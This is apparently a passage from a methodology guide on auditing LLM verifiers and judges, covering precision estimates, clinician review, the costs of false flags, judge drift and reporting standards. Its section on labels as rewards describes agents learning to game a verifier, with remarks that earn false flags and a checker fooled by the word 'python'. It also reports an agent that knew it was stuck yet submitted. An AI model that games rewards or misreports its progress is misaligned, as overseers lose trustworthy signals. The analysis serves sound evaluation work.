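Rewriting corrected 64% of the true hallucinations but introduced errors into 20% of the correct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted. It introduced about two errors for every five it removed.

The final answers still contained 76 claims labeled as refuted, of which 27 were correct and 49 were errors. Of the 49 errors, 26 were original errors that the system had failed to fix, 17 (35%) came from the rewriting, 3 were version mismatches, and 3 were new errors.

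These counts cover only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end. The researchers report 44 flags in the class where rewriting did harm, many more than the 17 errors, so some claims spoiled by rewriting may have passed the final check. The verifier accepts an answer with no remaining flags, but that answer may still be wrong.

The same limit applies to the main result, that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. If the verifier accepted 452 wrong claims, there was about one wrong claim for every four answers. The researchers also describe the fall from 284 true hallucinations to 32 answers as roughly an order of magnitude, but the first figure counts claims and the second counts answers. The number of claims fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six.

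| | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine errors that the verifier refuted | 284 | 49 |
| Wrong claims that it accepted (estimated) | 452 | 452 |
| **Total** | **736** | **501** |

On this estimate, the system removed about a third of the wrong claims. The reduction would be 62% at the low end of the probe's interval and 19% at the high end. The calculation assumes that rewriting left the accepted claims unchanged, and it omits any spoiled claims that passed the final check. This rough estimate gives a better idea than the 1.7% figure of what a reader of the final answers would encounter.

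### Who decided which claims were wrong

The audit is strong because the researchers classified all 606 flags and also sampled the accepted claims. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system on cancer guidelines. Several medical experts reviewed the output, but they saw only samples of it.

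In the cardiology audit, a computer scientist on the team apparently assigned the first labels. An internist then reviewed the 62 distinct cases labelled true hallucinations, confirmed 59 and moved three to the cross-source class. No clinician is reported to have checked the cases labelled verifier error. The internist's review could therefore remove true hallucinations from the count but not add any, so it could only lower the measured precision.

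The 113 flags that both models supported and the audit rejected are the obvious place to look for mislabelled cases. If all of them were real errors, precision would be 66% instead of 47%. That is unlikely, but if a quarter of them were, precision would rise to 51%. The researchers plan to re-examine them.

The probe was less blind than it could have been. The verifier had accepted all 100 claims, so a reviewer who knew the design could infer the verdict. Mixing in some flagged claims would have prevented this and also produced labels for both kinds of claim from the same person under the same conditions.

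A second clinician would show how far the results depend on one doctor's judgement. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians checked statements about hospital patients against the patients' records. On short claims from summaries written by a language model, they agreed 88.5% of the time. But where at least one clinician had answered "not supported", agreement was only 34%. That figure is low partly because it leaves out every claim that all three accepted. Even so, a reported error is much more open to dispute than an accepted claim, and the verifier's precision depends on reported errors.

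Raw agreement between two clinicians wouldn't be enough. Cecil and Freedman had pairs of medical experts judge 114 passages on which earlier reviewers or a language model had disagreed. The experts agreed on 81% of them, but in nearly all of those cases both saw an error. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.05.

The second clinician would need to judge only the 160 distinct cases, rather than all 606 flags, and the 100 accepted claims. These 260 judgements would take about 22 hours at five minutes each. If the clinician has less time, the 75 verifier-error cases should come first, followed by the five errors from the probe, since reversing even one of those five could change the estimated number of missed errors by about a third.

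## Deciding what to do with the verifier and reporting the audit

The audit of the 1,000 failed runs found that about 60% of the "environment failure" labels are correct and that the verifier caught about 65% of the environment failures. Whether that is good enough depends on how the team will use the labels. The team has five main options and can choose a different one for each use.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
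|---|---|
| Use the labels as they are | Both kinds of mistake are rare enough for the purpose |
| Publish only corrected totals | Many single labels are wrong, but the sample gives a usable estimate of the share |
| Merge classes | The verifier confuses two labels that call for the same action |
| Have people check the flags | Enough flags are real to repay the reading time |
| Withdraw the label | Flagged cases are hardly more likely than others to have the error |

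The team can publish the corrected share of 18.4%, with its interval of 12% to 25%. Experts should check each flag before anyone uses it to repair a site or excuse a run. Reading the 150 flagged runs outside the sample would take about 38 hours and remove about 60 false flags, but it would not recover the failures the verifier missed. Withdrawing the verifier would make sense if it barely distinguished real tool failures from sound trajectories, as was the case for the scanner Mohl and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

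Merging two labels helps only if readers don't need the distinction between them. In the example with 10% environment failures, 20% task defects and 70% agent errors, only 39% of the three-label verifier's "environment failure" labels are correct. If the team merged that label with "task defect" into "not the agent's fault", 68% of the merged labels would be correct. That would be enough for some purposes, but an engineer would no longer know whether to repair the site or the test.

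*Architecture Matters* (2026) compares question-answering systems whose source documents contain planted falsehoods. Its judge agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 answers when it used seven classes, and on 88.0% after the researchers merged them into five. "Uncertain but correct", which the judge had used five times and got right twice, was merged into another class. "Correct with detection" remained separate, although the judge was right in only 16 of the 33 cases where it used that label.

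### What a false flag costs

Suppose a correct flag is worth *b* and a false one costs *c*. At a precision of *P*, the average gain per flag is *P* × *b* − (1 − *P*) × *c*. This is positive only if *P* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). With invented costs, the same verifier needs a very different precision for each job:

| Use of the flag | Gain if correct | Loss if false | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
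| Choosing which runs an engineer reads | $75 | $25 | 25% |
| Excluding runs from a benchmark | $100 | $200 | 67% |
| Excusing runs in training | $100 | $1,000 | 91% |

A false flag in a reading queue wastes 15 minutes of a reader's time. In a benchmark, it removes one of the agent's mistakes from the score, and in training, it can reward that mistake repeatedly.

The 95% interval for the verifier's precision is 46% to 72%. The whole interval is above 25%, so the verifier is good enough to choose runs for reading, but it is clearly not good enough for training. The threshold for exclusion, 67%, falls inside the interval, so the sample doesn't show whether the verifier is good enough for that use, and the team has no good reason to assume it is. This calculation leaves out missed failures because the team would miss them without a verifier too. They would matter if the alternative were to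 read every run.

Exclusion can also distort a comparison between agents. Suppose agents A and B each succeed in 1,000 of 2,000 runs, and the environment causes 184 of each agent's failures. Excluding only those 184 would give both agents 55.1%. But if the verifier's specificity is 90% on A's failures and 80% on B's, it will exclude 200 of A's runs and 283 of B's. The scores become 55.6% and 58.2%, so B appears nearly three points better only because the verifier more often mistakes its errors for website failures.

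### When the label becomes a reward

Training adds the danger that an agent will learn to produce whatever earns a false flag. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its rate. In one study, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's maths score only from about 76% to 72%. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

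A precision figure can't show which kind of error a verifier makes. The team should look for what its 20 confirmed false flags have in common, such as the agent's remark that "the site seems to be down". The team could then add that remark to copies of a few ordinary logs and see whether the verifier labels the copies differently. If the verifier does, training would probably teach the agent to make similar remarks.

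A weak verifier can still contribute to training if its labels have limited influence. Gupta and Joshi describe one with a precision of only 25% to 39% that improved results when researchers used it to weight the votes among a model's answers, but made them worse when used to discard answers.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training only on a verifier's rejections when they are much more reliable than its approvals. In the running example, 92% of the sampled "agent error" labels were correct, so the team might penalise runs with that label and give no credit for runs labelled "environment failure". This is an extrapolation, because most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies in which verifiers judged long agent tasks.

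### Keeping tuning cases out of the test

The team can use the experts' 24 corrections to improve the verifier's prompt, but it then can't use the 100 audited runs to measure how well the new version works. A prompt rewritten until it handles 20 known false flags will score well on those 20, whether or not it works on other runs.

Just choosing the best of several prompts has a similar effect. Suppose ten prompts are each 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently. On a test of 50 cases, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, but it is still partly luck.

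In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues checked a scanner for refusals on 400 labelled samples and measured 99.0% accuracy across four classes. After reading the results, they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the same samples again. This is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but measuring the revised scanner's accuracy would require new cases.

The team therefore needs a fresh sample for the new prompt, drawn from runs that were not used to rewrite it and stratified by the new labels. The estimate of 18.4% remains valid because it is based on the experts' judgements and the original random sample.

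### When to audit again

A new verifier model is the clearest reason for a new audit. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Switching from the old version to the new one changed 37% to 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30%. This was 12 to 35 percentage points more than the change from rerunning one version. One new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal. That version could still tell good code from bad, so a judge can fail on one kind of material and work on another.

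Zhang and Yang suggest a check of about 200 calls on fixed cases of known quality before a new judge goes into use:

- If more than half of the scores have the same value, withhold the judge.
- If the order of the cases has changed more than it does between two runs of one version, rescore the old cases.
- If only the general level of the scores has moved, recalibrate.

They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check correctly indicated that recalibration was needed but underestimated how often the two versions disagreed. They put 12.5% of cases in the fixed set on different sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% in a larger set.

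Providers sometimes change a model without notice. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled cases. The cases never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. This method caught an unannounced change of Gemini version in all 60 simulated runs. Its statistical test stays valid however often someone checks the results. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new case, gave false alarms in 75% of runs with no change.

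A verifier can also become less accurate without changing. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this *judge drift* in *PromptOps* and attribute it to changes in users' behaviour, policies or the mix of cases. The team can't detect this drift with a fixed set of old cases, so it also needs to read new ones.

The verifier needs another audit when the agent is new or retrained, because the agent may make kinds of mistakes the verifier has not encountered. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

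Changes to the environment matter too, even if the tasks stay the same. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presented the same tools to agents in up to 32 equivalent ways, for example by merging several functions into one. Success rates ranged from zero to 97%, and the kinds of failure changed with the presentation.

### A small schedule

hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, recommends human review at regular intervals and after any material change. Its author mostly looks for more examples of known errors but always reads some random cases as well. For the team with the web agent, this could look as follows:

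| When | What | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | The current verifier relabels the 100 audited runs | Detect a change in the verifier |
| Every month | Experts read 10 flagged and 20 unflagged new runs, chosen at random | Track accuracy |
| Every month | Experts read up to 10 hand-picked runs, such as those from new sites | Find new problems and improve the prompt |
| After a change of verifier, agent, task mix or environment | Experts read a new random sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs | Replace the old accuracy figures |

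The monthly reading takes each expert about ten hours. The weekly check works only if nobody uses the 100 audited runs to rewrite the prompt, so the hand-picked runs should be used for rewriting instead. The hand-picked runs must be left out of the accuracy estimates because nobody knows how likely each one was to be selected.

Ten flagged runs are too few to estimate precision closely, but they can reveal a large drop. If precision were 60%, the experts would find two or fewer real failures among the ten only about 1% of the time. If it had fallen to 20%, they would do so 68% of the time.

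### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the results from the published report. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for automated literature screening, asks for complete confusion matrices so that readers can apply their own costs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks how researchers classified refusals and malformed outputs, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* asks for the judge's exact version, prompt and configuration. For the running example, a full report could fit on one page:

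| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 failed runs of one web agent, with dates and sites |
| Verifier | Exact model version, prompt and settings, all fixed before the draw |
| Selection rule | Random draw within each label, with the program and its seed |
| Counts per stratum | 50 of 200 flagged runs and 50 of 800 unflagged runs |
| Reviewers | Two web-testing specialists who did not build the verifier, a third for disputes, and a table of the original judgements |
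| Blinding | Reviewers saw the full logs but not the verifier's labels, reasons or highlights |
| Undecidable cases | None (otherwise the number in each stratum and the resulting range) |
| Confusion matrix | Flagged: 30 real, 20 false. Unflagged: 4 missed, 46 correct. Weights: 4 and 16 |
| Intervals | Precision 46% to 72%, recall 42% to 83%, allowing for sampling error only |
| Exclusions | Runs left out before or after the draw, with reasons, including those without a valid label |
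| Released examples | The codebook and several runs from each cell of the matrix, including borderline ones |

Excluding invalid judgements from an audit can change its conclusion. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow research-integrity rules, three people labelled 1,000 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with their majority on 91.5% of the 973 responses for which it returned a valid judgement, and GPT-5.5 on 90.8% of 997. If we count the invalid judgements as failures, the paper's counts give about 89.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 90.5% for GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead.

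### HiL-Bench: a judge that agrees with itself

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for help when a task lacks necessary information. A language model, Sonnet 4, sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type of failure. The researchers report a kappa of 0.928 between separate runs of Sonnet 4 as the judge. They also read random subsets of its labels and refined the definitions until they saw no more systematic disagreements.

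The self-agreement of 0.928 measures consistency, so it doesn't limit how many mistakes the judge repeats in every run. It does rule out frequent changes of answer, which would make the judge inaccurate. If two runs disagree on 10% of cases, at least one run is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 5%.

Other studies show how large the difference can be. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.979 on one benchmark, but swapping the order of the two answers changed 36.7% of its verdicts. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked faulty passages in AI-written stories. In Hausa, its categories agreed across runs at 0.91, but only 8% of the passages it marked exactly matched passages people had marked, or 46% under a more lenient rule. The people also agreed with each other less than the judge's runs did, so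 the difficulty of the task may explain part of the gap.

The spot-checks in HiL-Bench are better evidence than the kappa, but the paper doesn't give their size or results. They also guided the definitions, so they count as part of tuning. Some of the published shares come from few cases. In one group of failures, the judge labeled 45% as cases where Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was stuck and submitted anyway. That is 9 of 20 runs, with an exact confidence interval of 23% to 68% even if every label is correct.

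Trinh and colleagues checked another judge in the same paper more thoroughly. This judge decides whether an agent's question concerns information missing from the task. Two people labelled a held-out set, and a third settled their disagreements. On that set, the judge had 97% precision and 91% recall. Readers would also need the number of question pairs to calculate intervals for these figures.

### The tool-schema study: blinding that hid the evidence

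Liu and colleagues used fixed rules to assign each failed run to one of seven failure types. To check the rules, they had three language models label a sample of 150 failed runs without seeing the original labels. They state that this is an audit against model "proxies" and not human validation.

At least two of the three models agreed on 88% of the runs. This figure measures agreement among the models, not the accuracy of the rules. The rules had put 45 of the 150 runs into two types that no model ever chose. Technical flags in the record define those two types, and the researchers had removed the flags along with the labels. When the rules had chosen one of the other five types and a majority label existed, the two labels matched in 77% of cases.

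These figures imply that the models confirmed between 67 and 81 of the 150 labels, or about half. The models had no chance to confirm 45 of the others, so the unconfirmed labels are not necessarily wrong. A rule that checks whether an agent left a transaction open is probably right about that, but the open transaction may not explain the failure. Liu and colleagues sensibly use the labels only to compare overall patterns of failure, not to explain single runs.

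A better test would keep the flags and hide only the rule's conclusion. Likewise, the team with the web agent should leave the server's error codes in the logs it prepares for blind review.

### When a paper gives only one number

Papers often report just "agreement" or "accuracy on a manual sample". Readers first need to know who agreed with whom. In SciIntBench, the two model judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.942 but with people at only 0.857 and 0.868. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes agreement between two automated methods as corroborating evidence, not independent human validation.

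If a verifier's accuracy was measured against human judgments, the next thing to check is the sample size. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, mentions a verifier with 95.6% accuracy on a manually assessed sample. That could mean 43 correct out of 45, with an exact interval of 85% to 99%, or 956 out of 1,000, with an interval of 94% to 97%. The survey recommends that researchers report sensitivity, specificity and patterns of disagreement as well as accuracy.

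A reader who also knows how often the verifier flags cases can work out limits on the other measures. At 95.6% accuracy, false flags and missed errors together make up 4.4% of all cases. Precision is lowest if as many of these mistakes as possible are false flags. Recall is lowest if all of them are missed errors, unless the verifier flags fewer than 4.4% of cases. In that case every flag could be false and the remaining mistakes could all be missed errors, so both measures could be zero. Ignoring sampling error, the limits are:

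| Share of cases flagged | True share of errors | Lowest possible precision | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6% to 24.4% | 78% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.6% to 9.4% | 12% | 53% |
| 2% | 2.4% to 6.4% | 0% | 0% |

An accuracy that is reassuring for a common label is therefore almost uninformative for a rare one. The limits hold only if the manual sample was random. If the sample contained only flagged cases, the "accuracy" is precision. If it had equal numbers from each class, readers need the confusion matrix to adjust the figure.
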